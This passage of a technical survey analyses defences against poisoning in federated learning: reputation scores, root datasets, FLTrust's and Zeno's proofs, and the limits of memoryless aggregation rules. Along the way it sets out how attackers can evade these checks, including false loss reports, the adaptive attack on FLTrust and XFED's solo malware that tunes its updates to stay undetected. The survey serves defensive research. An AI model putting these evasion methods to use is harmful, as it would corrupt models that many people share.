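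FPP also relies on clients to report their losses truthfully. The server takes a plain average of the reports, so one client could make it discard a good round and penalise everyone who trained in it by reporting an enormous loss. The attack tests covered harmful updates but not false loss reports.

### Several signals, and ratings by other clients

A server can combine several imperfect signs of trouble. Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, use three.

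- The cosine between a client's update and the average of its own past updates.
- The distance of the update from the round's mean, with each parameter scaled by its variance.
- The client's participation rate and the regularity of its response times.

The server gives more weight to the signals that best separate clients it already suspects from the rest, so early misjudgements can influence later judgements.

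The signals cover different kinds of attack, but an attacker can satisfy each of them. A client that is harmful from the start can be consistent with its own past, and a malicious client can respond on time. The round's mean is a sound standard only if attackers are a minority, which FLARE assumes. Younesi and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score, which is 1 when the server flags every attacker and no honest clients. On CIFAR-10, the score was 0.79 under label flipping but 0.29 under ALIE, an attack that imitates the statistics of honest updates.

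Clients can also rate one another. Seidi, Roy and Das (2025), in *Enhancing Federated Survival Analysis through Peer-Driven Client Reputation in Healthcare*, simulated ten medical centres that jointly predict how long patients survive. Each centre tests how another's update changes its own model's C-index, the share of patient pairs that the model ranks in the right order. A centre's reputation rises or falls by

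α × the sum of (rater's reputation × reported change in C-index).

Raters with good reputations therefore have more influence, but those reputations come from other ratings. A proof that the scores converge to each client's true reliability assumes reliable feedback. Without a limit on the reported changes, one dishonest rater can outweigh several honest ones. If three raters with reputation 1 rate a harmful centre, and two report a fall of 0.05 each while the third reports a rise of 0.5, the total is +0.4 and the centre's reputation goes up.

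Seidi and colleagues protect patients' privacy by adding noise to the copy of an update that other centres see, while the server receives the original. A malicious centre could exploit this by sending its peers a good update and the server a harmful one, unless the server checks that the two roughly match.

### How fast a score falls and recovers

The formula R(new) = 0.9 × R(old) + 0.1 × s is an exponential average, so the weight of each round's mark, s, falls by 10% with every later mark. A client that starts with a score of 1 and always gets a mark of 0 has a score of 0.9ⁿ after n marks. The score is 0.31 after 11 marks and 0.28 after 12, so it takes 12 observed rounds to fall below 0.3. If the server weights updates by the score, the client's 12 harmful updates together count as much as 7.2 updates at full weight.

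If a client's reputation takes about 12 rounds of participation to fall, the number of training rounds needed depends on how often the server samples that client. When the server samples 100 of 10,000 clients each round, a given client takes part about once in 100 rounds, so the fall takes about 1,200 rounds. With a million phones and 50 sampled each round, it would take about 240,000, even if the phones had permanent identities. Younesi and colleagues sampled 10 of 100 clients for 200 rounds, which gives about 20 observations of each client. Regatti and colleagues saw all eight clients in every round, so their scores were based on far more observations of each client than the same number of rounds would provide in a large federation.

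Sampling may also have contributed to FoolsGold's weaker results in the tests by Awan and colleagues. With 10% of clients taking part in each round, its accuracy was lower and attacks succeeded more often than in its original evaluation. But the new tests also used more clients and divided the data differently, so they do not isolate the effect of sampling.

The 12-round figure assumes that the server catches the attacker every time. If the attacker's marks average 0.2, its score takes 20 observed rounds to fall below 0.3, and if they average 0.3 or more, the score never settles below 0.3. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026) used the same factor of 0.9 and starting score of 1. The scores of attackers who began reversing their updates in round 10 fell below 0.3 by round 30, while honest clients' scores stayed above 0.85.

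The other main kind of rule penalises bad behaviour sharply and lets the score recover only slowly. FPP multiplies the score by 0.85 after a bad round and by 1.2 after a good one. This form allows slow recovery, but with these factors one good round more than makes up for one bad round, since 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02. With a recovery factor of 1.02 instead of 1.2, it would take nine good rounds. FLARE subtracts 0.15 for suspicious behaviour and adds 0.05 for good behaviour. The table applies each rule to a client that starts at 1, behaves badly until its score is below 0.3 and then behaves well.

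| Rule | Bad rounds to fall below 0.3 | Good rounds to return to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential average (0.9 and 0.1) | 12 | 19 |
| FPP (× 0.85 and × 1.2) | 8 | 7 |
| FLARE (−0.15 and +0.05) | 5 | 13 |

The exponential average takes a long time to return to 0.9 because its steps shrink as the score approaches 1. It rises quickly at first, and four good rounds raise the score from 0.28 to above 0.5. This matters for on-off attacks, in which a client alternates between harmful and honest behaviour.

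Slow recovery also hurts honest clients with unusual data. Suppose such a client looks suspicious in 30% of its rounds. With FLARE's steps, it loses an average of 0.045 per round and gains 0.035, so its score drifts towards zero. Under the exponential average, the score would settle around 0.7. Seidi and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they varied α. At 0.05, noisy centres kept high scores for a long time. At 0.2 and 0.5, their scores fell quickly, but the system risked penalising centres for minor fluctuations.

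### Newcomers and clients with low scores

A new client has no record, so the designer must choose its starting score. CONTRA, FPP and the survival-analysis system start clients at 1, FLARE at 0.5 and ByGARS++ at 0. A high starting score helps attackers who can register again under a new name. Under the exponential average, each new identity that starts at 1 gives an attacker the weight of about seven full updates before its score falls below 0.3. Starting at 0.5 reduces this to about two.

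A low starting score delays the influence of honest newcomers. A client that starts at 0 and always behaves well needs seven observed rounds to rise above 0.5, which takes about 700 training rounds in the federation of 10,000. Until then, the server gives its updates little weight.

The server can either give low-scoring clients less weight, which leaves them some influence, or exclude them. If six honest clients score 0.9 and four attackers score 0.3, weighting by score gives the attackers 18% of the total weight, compared with 40% under equal weighting. FLARE combines the two approaches by giving full weight to clients above a threshold, partial weight to those between half the threshold and the threshold, and none to the rest. Removing the partial weights lowered accuracy more than removing any other component, from 85.1% to 76.7% on CIFAR-10 with 30% of clients malicious. Younesi and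 colleagues attribute the benefit to keeping useful information from honest clients that look suspicious.

Partial weights protect the model only if the server also limits the length of updates. Otherwise, an attacker whose weight is 0.3 can cancel the reduction by sending an update more than three times as long. FLARE shortens long updates to the median length, which is a safe limit if most participants are honest.

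*Secure-CHG* (2026) gives history a smaller role. A client's weight is its measured contribution in the current round plus λ times the difference between its reputation and the average. With λ = 0.1, a reputation 0.2 below average lowers a client's weight by 0.02, regardless of its contribution.

A server that selects clients by reputation can stop a harmful update before it is sent, but it gets no new evidence about the clients it leaves out, so they cannot improve their scores. Under CONTRA's selection rule, this can happen to honest clients. After the first round, clients that passed have 1.1 points, those that failed have 0.9 and those that were absent still have 1. If the server always selected the highest scorers, absent clients would be selected only when others failed. Awan and colleagues also describe the ranking value as a probability of selection, which would give absent clients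 a chance.

*OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) uses reputation both to select participants and to weight their updates. Reputation makes up 30% of the selection score, with the rest coming from hardware (40%), spare capacity (20%) and network speed (10%). A well-equipped client with no reputation can therefore score 0.7, while a fully trusted client that is average on everything else scores 0.65. The weighting compensates for this, because the server multiplies each update's weight by the sender's reputation.

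### Rounds in which attackers outnumber honest clients

Sampling can give attackers a majority in one round even if they are a minority of all clients. In *DROP*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) estimate that attackers will dominate about a third of rounds when 40% of clients are malicious and 20 clients participate per round. A direct binomial calculation gives lower figures, 13% for a strict majority and 24% for at least half. Even at these rates, a defense that follows the majority would favor the attackers' updates in many rounds.

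DROP divides each round's updates into two groups by distance and treats the smaller group as suspicious. It keeps a penalty score for each client, starting at 0. The score rises by a fixed amount when the client's update is in the smaller group and falls by another fixed amount when it is not, but never below 0. In the basic version, the server uses an update only if it is in the larger group and its sender's score is 0. The server can also ban clients whose scores pass a limit.

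Suppose 11 attackers and nine honest clients take part in a round, and the grouping separates them perfectly. Without memory, the server would discard the nine honest updates and average the 11 malicious ones. With memory, it also rejects the attackers who still have penalty points from earlier rounds. The honest clients gain undeserved points but work them off in later rounds. If 40% of clients are malicious, an honest client would be in the minority in about 9% of its rounds, while an attacker would be in the majority, and so escape suspicion, in about 19%.

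This protection builds up gradually, so it does nothing if attackers dominate the first round, and an attacker has no penalty points when the server first selects it. The protection also requires the grouping to separate attackers from honest clients in most rounds. Syros and colleagues warn that it may miss backdoors that use very little poisoned data. For these, DROP has a separate step in which the server trains a cleaned copy of the model.

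With this memory, the server no longer needs honest clients to be the majority in every round, but it still needs them to be the majority in the federation as a whole. If 60% of all clients were malicious, honest clients would usually be in the smaller group. They would collect penalty points faster than the attackers, and the server would keep excluding them even in rounds where they were the majority.

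## What has been proved about trusted data and client history

When half or more of a learner's data may be false, the learner cannot tell from the data alone what is true. Suppose half of a set of measurements cluster around 10 and the other half, with the same spread, around 50. If an attacker invented one of the clusters, the learner cannot tell which from the measurements. A single measurement from a reliable source would be enough to identify the real cluster.

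In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) developed this idea into a theory called semi-verified learning. The learner receives n data points, of which a share α come from the distribution of interest and the rest may be anything. It also receives k verified points, which certainly come from that distribution. The question is how small k can be.

### Choosing from a short list

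The answer depends on list-decodable learning, a related problem in which the learner may return several estimates as long as one of them is accurate. If 20% of the points are genuine, an attacker can use the other 80% to build four imitations of the genuine cluster, so the list needs about five entries. It can stay that short because false points that resemble the genuine ones do little harm, and the rest form separate clusters.

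Charikar and colleagues show that each problem can be converted into the other. About log m verified points are enough to pick a good candidate from a list of m. Conversely, if k verified points are enough to learn from, a learner that has none can draw groups of k points from the untrusted data and compute one answer from each group. With α = 0.2 and k = 2, one group in 25 is entirely genuine, so a list of about a hundred answers will almost certainly include a good one.

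A few verified points can therefore be very useful even when they are too few to give a good estimate by themselves. One example is estimating an average in d dimensions when genuine points have a spread of σ in each direction. A single genuine point typically lies σ√d from the average, which is 100σ when d is 10,000. From the untrusted data, the learner can compute a short list with at least one candidate within a constant multiple of σ√(log(2/α)/α) of the average. For α = 0.2, that expression is about 3.4σ for any d. The learner can then use a few verified points to pick a good candidate from the list.

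The result requires that a substantial share of the untrusted points be genuine and come from the same distribution as the verified ones. Genuine points must not vary too widely in any direction, and there must be at least about d/α points in total. The general theorems also require a convex loss, so they do not cover neural networks. Even when these conditions hold, the bound can be too loose to guarantee anything useful. For linear classification, it limits the excess loss to a constant divided by √α, but a model with all its parameters at zero already has a loss of only 0.69.

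### Treating client updates as data points

In federated learning, the untrusted points are the clients' updates. *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (Zhao and Wan, 2023) adapts semi-verified learning to this setting without the intermediate list. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It finds the p directions in which the clients' updates vary most.
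2. If the variance is still above a threshold in all p directions, it removes some updates at random, preferring those that lie furthest out along these directions, and starts again.
3. Once the variance has fallen far enough, it averages the remaining updates and keeps the result in every direction except the top p.
4. In those p directions, it uses a gradient computed on its own clean data.

The server thus relies on clients where they broadly agree and on its own data where they don't. The theorem requires p to exceed 8/α, so p must be at least 41 if 20% of clients are honest. With p = 41, the server uses its own data to estimate the gradient in only 41 directions, even if the model has 100,000 parameters. If it has 100 clean examples, this estimate adds at most about 1.2σ² to the squared error, whereas estimating the whole gradient from the same examples could give a squared error of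 1,000σ².

The final model's error does not grow with the number of parameters. It is proportional to 1/√α if the malicious clients are chosen at random, and part of it becomes proportional to 1/α if the attacker can inspect every update before choosing which clients to corrupt. Zhao and Wan also prove that no method can do better, up to constant factors, when the server has very few examples (at most seven for 100,000 parameters and α = 0.2). Adding clients does not remove this part of the error.

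Besides strong convexity and a single distribution for all data, the guarantee has two demanding conditions. One is that the number of clients must be at least of the order of d/α, where d is the number of parameters and α is the fraction of clients that are honest. For 100,000 parameters and 20% honest clients, that means about 500,000 clients in every round, a hundred times as many as in the largest rounds typical of training on phones. Zhao and Wan acknowledge that they have no satisfactory bound when parameters far outnumber clients. In their test on handwritten digits, the method outperformed Zeno with 70% of clients malicious. However, that test used 500 clients and a network with about 25,000 parameters, so the theorem does not explain the result.

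The other condition is that the root dataset must be secret. If attackers know the server's examples, they can calculate its estimate and turn half of the updates into mirror images of honest ones, reflected through that estimate. The server then receives two clusters of updates at equal distances from its estimate and cannot use its data to tell which cluster is honest. Zhao and Wan conclude that once attackers know the clean data, the server can do no better than use those data alone.

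### Zeno's guarantee

Zeno ranks updates by how much they lower the loss on a fresh sample of server data, and discards the b lowest-ranked of the m updates. Xie and colleagues proved a guarantee for Zeno that, unlike the results above, does not require a convex loss and allows different clients to be malicious in different rounds. The guarantee does require at least one honest client, a representative sample, and b to be at least q, the number of malicious clients.

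The theorem bounds the average squared length of the true gradient over T rounds, which would approach zero if training converged. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The other does not shrink, and is proportional to

V × (b − q + 1)(m − q)/(m − b)²

where V is the variance of one honest client's update. The table gives the factor that multiplies V for 20 clients.

| Malicious clients (q) | Updates discarded (b) | Factor |
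|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 12 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 16 | 6.75 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 16 | 2.5 |
| 19 | 19 | 1 |

If the server knows how many clients are malicious, the factor is 1/(m − q), the same as for an average of all the honest updates. The guarantee weakens quickly if the server overestimates that number. With eight malicious clients and 16 updates discarded, the bound is nearly seven times as large as it would be with a single honest client and the correct number of updates discarded.

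The bound does not include the number of server examples, so Xie and colleagues conclude that one example per round is enough in theory. A small calculation contradicts this. Suppose the model is a single number x, the loss on an example z is (x − z)²/2, and z is equally likely to be 10 or −10. The expected loss is lowest at x = 0. The model is currently at 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and there are two clients. The honest client has plenty of data and sends a gradient of 1, which would move the model to 0.9. The attacker sends −3, which would move it to 1.3.

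The server draws one example and discards the update with the lower score. It keeps the honest update if it draws −10 and the attacker's if it draws 10, because 1.3 is closer to 10 than 0.9 is. On average the model moves to 1.1, away from the minimum, although the theorem implies that the expected loss should fall. The attacker cannot see the sample, but the server uses it to choose an update, so the chosen update's score tends to overstate its quality. With 100 examples, the server would keep the attacker's update about 14% of the time and the model would make progress. With 1,000, it would almost never keep the attacker's update.

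Zeno's guarantee needs a sample large enough to rank the updates reliably. Zhao and Wan put Zeno's error at the order of √(d/N), where N is the number of server examples. That is hardly better than training on those examples alone.

### FLTrust's theorem

Cao and colleagues prove a bound for FLTrust, which weights updates by their agreement with a reference update, under the following assumptions.

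- The loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere at a rate of at least μ. Its gradient changes at a rate of at most L.
- Each client takes one training step per round.
- The root dataset and all the clients' datasets are independent samples from one distribution, and gradients on them rarely take extreme values.

Their Theorem 1 covers "an arbitrary number of malicious clients". With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the model after t rounds and the best model is at most

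(1 − ρ)ᵗ × starting distance + 12ηΔ₁/ρ

where η is the learning rate. The first term is meant to shrink as training proceeds. The second is the error that remains, and it depends on

Δ₁ = σ₁ × √(2(d ln 6 + ln(3/δ))/N)

where σ₁ measures the noise in the gradients, d is the number of parameters and N is the number of root examples.

The number of honest clients appears nowhere in the bound. The reason lies in the first step of the proof, Lemma 1, which limits how far the combined update g can be from the true gradient ∇F, given the reference g₀:

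‖g − ∇F‖ ≤ 3‖g₀ − ∇F‖ + 2‖∇F‖.

Cao and colleagues prove the lemma using only the facts that every accepted update has the same length as the reference and points less than 90 degrees away from it. They do not use the fact that honest clients send good updates, so the lemma would hold even if there were no honest clients. The guarantee therefore depends entirely on the accuracy of the reference, and hence on the root dataset.

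A small error bound therefore requires many root examples. The error term grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to root examples. For a model with 100,000 parameters, the factor multiplying σ₁ falls to 1 only with about 360,000 root examples, six times the number of training images in MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. With the 100 root examples in Cao and colleagues' experiments, the factor is about 60. Most of those experiments also trained neural networks, whose loss is not convex, on clients with different data.

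There is a more basic problem, because the first term of the bound never shrinks. The proof multiplies the distance to the best model in each round by

1 − ρ = √(1 − μ²/(4L²)) + 24ηΔ₂ + 2ηL

where Δ₂ is another sampling error of the root data. The proof sets the learning rate at μ/(2L²), so the last term equals μ/L. If μ/L is 0.5, the first and last terms already add up to about 0.97 + 0.5 = 1.47, and they exceed 1 for every possible ratio. Cao and colleagues state the limit of the bound only for the case where this multiplier is below 1, but with their learning rate that case never occurs. Other learning rates do not help. Lemma 1 allows an error twice as long as the true gradient, which is enough to turn a step towards the minimum into an equal step away from it.

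The gap in the proof matters in practice, because FLTrust depends on help from honest clients that the proof leaves out. In the five-client example used earlier, the reference was (3, 4), and it pointed exactly at the best model, 50 units away. If every client is malicious and sends an update at 89 degrees to the reference, each gets a trust score of only 0.017, but the server divides by the sum of the scores, so the combined update still has the reference's full length of 5. The loss rises from 125 to 125.8, and it will keep rising if the attackers repeat this every round, even though the root dataset is perfect. If a single honest client sent (6, 8) alongside nine such attackers, it would hold 86% of the weight and the loss would fall.

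### Is judging updates as hard as learning?

FLTrust's experiments suggest that a server can judge updates with a dataset too small to train a good model. Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, argue that judging updates cannot be separated from learning a model in this way. They describe each task as a game.

In the judging game, a challenger prepares one benign and one harmful update and gives the judge one of them. The judge has its own data and perhaps other information, such as other clients' updates, and must decide which kind it received. A judge with an advantage of 1 is always right.

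In the learning game, a participant tries to produce a model whose loss is within ε of the best possible on the whole distribution, using only its own data. Raynal and Troncoso define the participant's learning potential, or how much it could gain from collaboration, as the difference between its success with everyone's data combined and its success with its own data alone. A server can be the participant in either game.

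Raynal and Troncoso prove one theorem for each of two families of rules. Distance-based rules accept an update if it is close enough to a reference. FLTrust's angle can be treated as a distance because the server rescales all updates to the same length. According to the first theorem, a participant that judges perfectly with a distance-based rule can also win the learning game for every ε. They sketch the proof in three steps.

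1. To set the reference and the cut-off so that the rule never errs, the participant must already know which updates help the model and which harm it.
2. A participant that can recognise good updates can also find them, by searching the region around the reference until it reaches one that passes.
3. With these updates it can train a good model alone, so it has nothing to gain from the other clients.

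Behaviour-based rules, such as Zeno and error-rate-based rejection, test how well a model performs with an update. For these rules, the theorem defines an update as harmful if it fails the test on the whole distribution. The judge has to estimate the result from its own data. According to Raynal and Troncoso, the judge's advantage in judging is proportional to its advantage in learning. If its data represent the distribution well, its estimates are accurate, but a standard result in learning theory then implies that it can train a nearly optimal model on the same data. If the judge could learn a lot from another client, that client must have data of a kind the judge lacks, and the judge's estimates are poor on such data.

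They conclude that a server able to judge updates well has little to learn from its clients and might as well train the model itself and send them the result. A server that needs its clients will make mistakes that an attacker can exploit.

To test the second theorem, they trained a digit classifier with ten participants. Nine each held 5% to 15% of the training images, and the tenth acted as judge with varying amounts of data. When the judge held a random 10% of the images, it accepted 31.5% of harmful updates under a rule that compares each update's loss with that of the judge's own model, and 36.9% under a rule that rejects updates based on error rate. With more data, the judge was more accurate but had less to gain from the other participants. Raynal and Troncoso found the same pattern when the server was the judge.

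All ten participants in this experiment were honest. An update counted as harmful if it failed the rule's test on the complete dataset, so many of the updates that the judge wrongly accepted may have been only slightly worse than the cut-off. The percentages do not show how much damage those updates would do. Raynal and Troncoso point out that the percentages may also be too optimistic, because an attacker would design its updates to pass the test.

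### The reply

The first theorem applies only to servers with perfect judgement, so it does not cover real servers, whose judgement is useful but imperfect. For these, Raynal and Troncoso argue that the cut-off limits honest and malicious clients alike. They tested this with a rule in which each participant shortens the others' updates to lie within a set distance of its own. At a distance of 0.5, participants learned nothing in 50 passes through the data, and two attackers among 20 participants made little progress. At a distance of 5, honest participants learned quickly, but the attackers replaced almost the whole model with zeros. This rule does trade learning speed against protection from attackers, but it limits only the size of a deviation. A rule that also considers direction, as FLTrust does, need not slow both groups equally.

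The proof sketches also contain steps that a full proof would have to justify. The first sketch assumes that harmless updates are useful. An update of zero does no harm, but a participant that found only such updates would never learn anything. The sketch also assumes that a participant that can recognise good updates can find them by search, which Raynal and Troncoso admit is inefficient. With 100,000 parameters, such a search could be practically impossible even for a participant whose data contain all the necessary information.

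The second sketch shows that representative data are enough both for judging updates and for learning. To prove that the two advantages are proportional, it would also have to show that a server cannot judge updates well without such data. In learning theory, "representative" means that the data give an accurate estimate of the loss for every model the learner might consider, but a server needs accurate estimates only for the updates it has received.

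By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on random samples, about 335 examples are enough to estimate the error rates of 20 given models to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence for all 20 at once. For 1,000 models, about 530 are enough. A few hundred examples can therefore rule out very bad models, though they might be far too few to train a good one. This works only if the attackers do not know the examples.

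But the number of examples needed rises steeply with the precision required. Estimating the same 20 error rates to within one percentage point takes about 33,000 examples, and a single update may change the error rate by less than one point. The judge in the digit test had only about 6,000 images, so its many mistakes are unsurprising. A server with little data can reject updates that do obvious damage, but it cannot reliably detect small harm in a single round.

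Cao and colleagues' test supports the reply. A model trained on the 100 root examples alone had an error rate of 21%. When the server used those examples to weight updates from 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, the error rate was 5% or 6% under every attack tried. The clients' updates could therefore improve the model a great deal, and the server weighted them well enough to gain most of that improvement. It did not have to classify every update correctly, because averaging many honest updates reduces the effect of errors in the weights. The result covers only the attacks in the test, though, and Cao and colleagues accept that stronger ones may exist.

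Semi-verified learning gives the reply a theoretical basis, since about log m verified points are enough to choose among m candidates that could never have been produced from those points alone. The rest of the information comes from the untrusted data, in which the honest clients agree with one another. Where they disagree, the conflict that Raynal and Troncoso describe returns. In Zhao and Wan's method, the server uses only its own data in the p most disputed directions, so it learns nothing from the clients there. In all other directions, it learns from the clients and hardly needs to judge them.

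Semi-verified learning therefore confines the dilemma to a small part of the model, such as 41 directions out of 100,000, but that part may be important. For example, the updates of the few clients with a rare digit may stand out in the very directions where the server relies on its own data. If the server's data lacks that digit, the model will not learn it.

### Why rules without memory can fail

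Harm that is too small to detect in one round can add up over many. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that this is unavoidable for rules that do not depend on who sent each update, meaning that their result stays the same if the updates are shuffled among the clients within each round. These include the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and any other rule that uses only the current round's updates. For every such rule, there is a strongly convex problem on which the expected loss stays above the minimum by at least a constant times δσ²/μ, however long training continues. Here δ is the share of malicious clients, σ² the variance of honest gradients and μ the curvature of the loss.

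The proof constructs two situations that such a rule cannot distinguish. The following version has 1,000 clients and a model that is a single number, x.

- In the first situation, every client is honest but the data are noisy. A client usually sends a gradient of x, but one time in 25 it sends x − 5. The average is x − 0.2, so the best value of x is 0.2.
- In the second, the 900 honest clients always send x, so the best value is 0. The other 100 are attackers, who take turns so that about 40 of them send x − 5 in each round.

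Either way, the server receives about 960 gradients of x and 40 of x − 5. The average gives the right answer in the first case and the wrong one in the second, while the median does the opposite. No other formula can do better, since its inputs are the same in both cases. The attackers' gradients look like ordinary noise in any single round, but they always point in the same direction.

A server that records what each client sends can distinguish the two situations. After 100 rounds of the first, about 98% of clients will have sent x − 5 at least once. In the second, only the 100 attackers will have sent it.

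Clean data can replace client history here, because the theorem does not cover rules that use information from outside the clients. If the server computed gradients on 100 honest examples with the same noise, it would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one x − 5 in the first situation and no chance in the second. A server that has only the clients' updates therefore needs their history, but one with a good enough root dataset may not, which is why Zeno's guarantee can allow the malicious clients to change from round to round.

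Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that a simple form of memory is enough to restore convergence. Each client sends a running average of its gradients, called momentum, instead of its latest gradient. If the average keeps 90% of its old value in each round, the variance of random noise falls to about a nineteenth, while a constant perturbation keeps its full size. In the example, an honest client's average would settle around x − 0.2 in the first situation and x in the second, but an attacker's would settle around x − 2. Because honest clients' averages are less noisy, attackers have to send smaller perturbations or stand out. With a suitable robust rule, momentum makes the remaining error shrink towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

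This result does not cover reputation systems, because its server keeps no score for any client, and the robust rule still needs an honest majority. Karimireddy and colleagues propose a rule that shortens updates far from the previous round's result. Their proof for this rule allows at most 10% of clients to be malicious and assumes that all clients draw on the same distribution and take part in every round. The impossibility theorem does not apply to a reputation rule such as ByGARS++, because the rule distinguishes between clients, but that does not prove that the rule converges.

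The theorem and the remedy assume that the same clients are malicious throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if a different group can be malicious in each round, the impossibility result extends to every rule that relies only on client updates, even if the rule remembers earlier rounds. In the example, the attacker could spread the x − 5 gradients over all 1,000 identities, and their records would then match those of honest clients with noisy data. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with some form of identification, which is practical for organisations but not for anonymous phones.

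## Experiments with clean and representative reference data

In theory, 100 root examples are far too few to guarantee anything about a neural network, but experiments can measure how well they work in practice. The tests most favourable to the defense use a clean root dataset that resembles the clients' data, so any failure in them is due to the method or the attack.

### FLTrust's original evaluation

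Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust in 2020 on six tasks. Two used handwritten digits, divided evenly among the clients in one task and unevenly in the other. The remaining four used pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10 photographs, microscope images of tissue from cancer patients, and phone sensor readings used to recognise activities such as walking or sitting. The sensor readings came from 30 people, each treated as a client.

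In every task, 20% of the clients were malicious, and every client took one training step in every round. Cao and colleagues drew the 100 root examples at random from the clients' pool of clean data, which guaranteed a good match, and then removed them from the clients' datasets. The table gives error rates, and its last three columns are for an attack designed against FLTrust.

| Task | Clients | Plain average, no attack | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, attacked | Trimmed mean, attacked | Median, attacked |
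|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, even | 100 | 4% | 4% | 4% | 11% | 13% |
| Digits, uneven | 100 | 4% | 5% | 6% | 22% | 90% |
| Clothing | 100 | 10% | 11% | 14% | 34% | 24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 16% | 18% | 20% | 69% | 82% |
| Activities | 30 | 3% | 4% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Tissue | 40 | 10% | 10% | 13% | 50% | 47% |

FLTrust's error was at most four percentage points above that of undefended training without an attack, as it was under the other untargeted attacks in the study. The activity task provides little evidence for this result, because the same attack raised the error of plain averaging only from 3% to 4%.

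Cao and colleagues also varied the number of attackers. Under the adaptive attack, FLTrust performed nearly as well as training with no defense and no attack when up to 40% of clients were malicious on the activity task, up to 60% on clothing and CIFAR-10, and over 60% on the evenly divided digits. For the unevenly divided digits, they give two figures that are hard to reconcile, "over 40%" and "up to 90%". On the same task, they tried root datasets of 50 to 500 examples and found that 100 were enough and that more helped only slightly.

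### The attack designed against FLTrust

The adaptive attack gives the attackers complete knowledge, including every honest update and the server's reference. In each round they first calculate the result g that the server would reach without an attack, and note whether each parameter would rise (s = +1) or fall (s = −1). They then look for updates that change the result to a g′ for which the following sum, taken over all parameters j, is as large as possible:

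Σ sⱼ × (gⱼ − g′ⱼ)

The sum measures how far the attack moves the model against the direction it would have taken without the attack. In the earlier five-client example, the honest clients alone would move the model by (3.49, 3.51), so both signs are +1. An attacker who sends (40, −20) changes the result to (3.57, 3.03), for a total of 0.4. Sending (−1, 2) changes it to (2.43, 3.69), for a total of about 0.9, which is close to the maximum for one attacker. The update (−1, 2) is at about 63 degrees to the reference and has a trust score of 0.45.

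The best update is easy to find with two parameters, but a neural network has far too many for an exact solution. Cao and colleagues therefore started from the Trim attack, which was designed against the trimmed mean and the median, and improved it over 100 rounds per attacker. In each round, they nudged the malicious update in a random direction, estimated how the sum changed and adjusted the update accordingly. The network for the digit tasks has more than 100,000 parameters, so 100 random directions cover very little of the space.

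The results suggest that the adaptive attack's search added little against FLTrust. On all six tasks, FLTrust's error under the adaptive attack was the same, to the nearest percentage point, as under the Trim attack it started from. Either almost no improvement on the Trim attack is possible against FLTrust, or the search was too weak to find a better attack. The search did help against the variant of FLTrust that includes the reference in the average. The adaptive attack defeated that variant, but the Trim attack did not.

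The attack also maximises damage one round at a time and aims only to reduce overall accuracy. The only backdoor attack in the evaluation was an older method, the scaling attack, in which malicious clients multiply their updates by the number of clients. It succeeded on at most 3% of the targeted inputs under FLTrust, compared with 96% under both the median and the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10. But FLTrust's rescaling cancels the multiplication. An attacker who knew this would have no reason to multiply the updates, so the result is better evidence for the rescaling than for the trust scores.

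The evaluation was also easier than ordinary federated learning because every client participated in every round and returned a single gradient after one step. Full participation meant the share of attackers never rose above its average by chance. Federated clients usually take many steps to reduce communication, which gives honest clients with different data more time to drift apart and attackers more opportunity to shape their updates.

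### A report that FLTrust fails

*FLAIR* (Sharma, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that FLTrust fails when 20–30% of clients are malicious. The paper presents a rival defense, a reputation system that needs no root dataset. The server measures how strongly each client's update reverses the direction of the last change to the shared model, and lowers the reputation of the clients with the highest and lowest measurements.

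FLTrust's main comparison covers four tasks, with 20% of clients malicious. It uses the Trim attack and the Krum attack, which adapts the same idea to target Krum. FLTrust's results were as follows.

| Task | Clients | No attack | Krum attack | Trim attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (accuracy) | 100 | 87.7% | 82.5% | 34.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | 10 | 68.1% | 65.3% | 64.2% |
| Handwritten characters (accuracy) | 35 | 82.7% | 79.5% | 79.3% |
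| Shakespeare's text (loss) | 10 | 1.62 | 1.67 | 1.68 |

FLTrust collapsed in one of the eight tests under attack and lost little performance in the other seven. On CIFAR-10 under the Krum attack, it did better than FLAIR, which reached 61.3%. The Shakespeare test, which used a small language model with about 140,000 parameters, was not demanding. The same two attacks raised the loss under plain averaging from 1.62 to at most 1.74, so FLTrust had little damage to prevent.

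The collapse on digits is still unexplained, since Cao and colleagues reported an error of only 6% for the same attack on unevenly divided digits. Both studies had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and divided the data by the same method, but Sharma and colleagues used a much higher learning rate (0.01 instead of 0.0003), fewer rounds and a somewhat larger network. Neither study varied these settings one at a time.

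Sharma and colleagues found that under the Trim attack, FLTrust gave more than a negligible weight to 45% of honest clients and 52% of malicious ones, averaged over 500 rounds. If the reference pointed in a random direction, about half of all clients would lie within 90 degrees of it, whether honest or not. The reference in this experiment was therefore no better than chance at separating honest clients from malicious ones. Even without an attack, FLTrust gave weight to only 48% of honest clients and was almost five percentage points less accurate than a plain average on digits. A reference can be this poor because the root examples are too few or unlike the clients' data, or because gradients computed on small batches are noisy. These figures are not enough to tell which cause applied.

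### Attackers who work alone

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) made the broadest later comparison in *XFED*, which proposes an attack, so they had no defense of their own to promote. They argue that most poisoning attacks are unrealistic because the attackers have to coordinate. In a system of a million phones, 20% of clients means 200,000 devices in constant contact with one another or with a central controller, which firewalls could detect. In XFED, malware on each device works alone and uses only that device's data and the shared models the server sends out.

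1. The malicious client trains honestly and gets an honest update.
2. It looks at how much the shared model changed in each of the last eight rounds, and from the typical size and variation of these changes it estimates how far an update can deviate without standing out.
3. It moves its honest update backwards by that distance.

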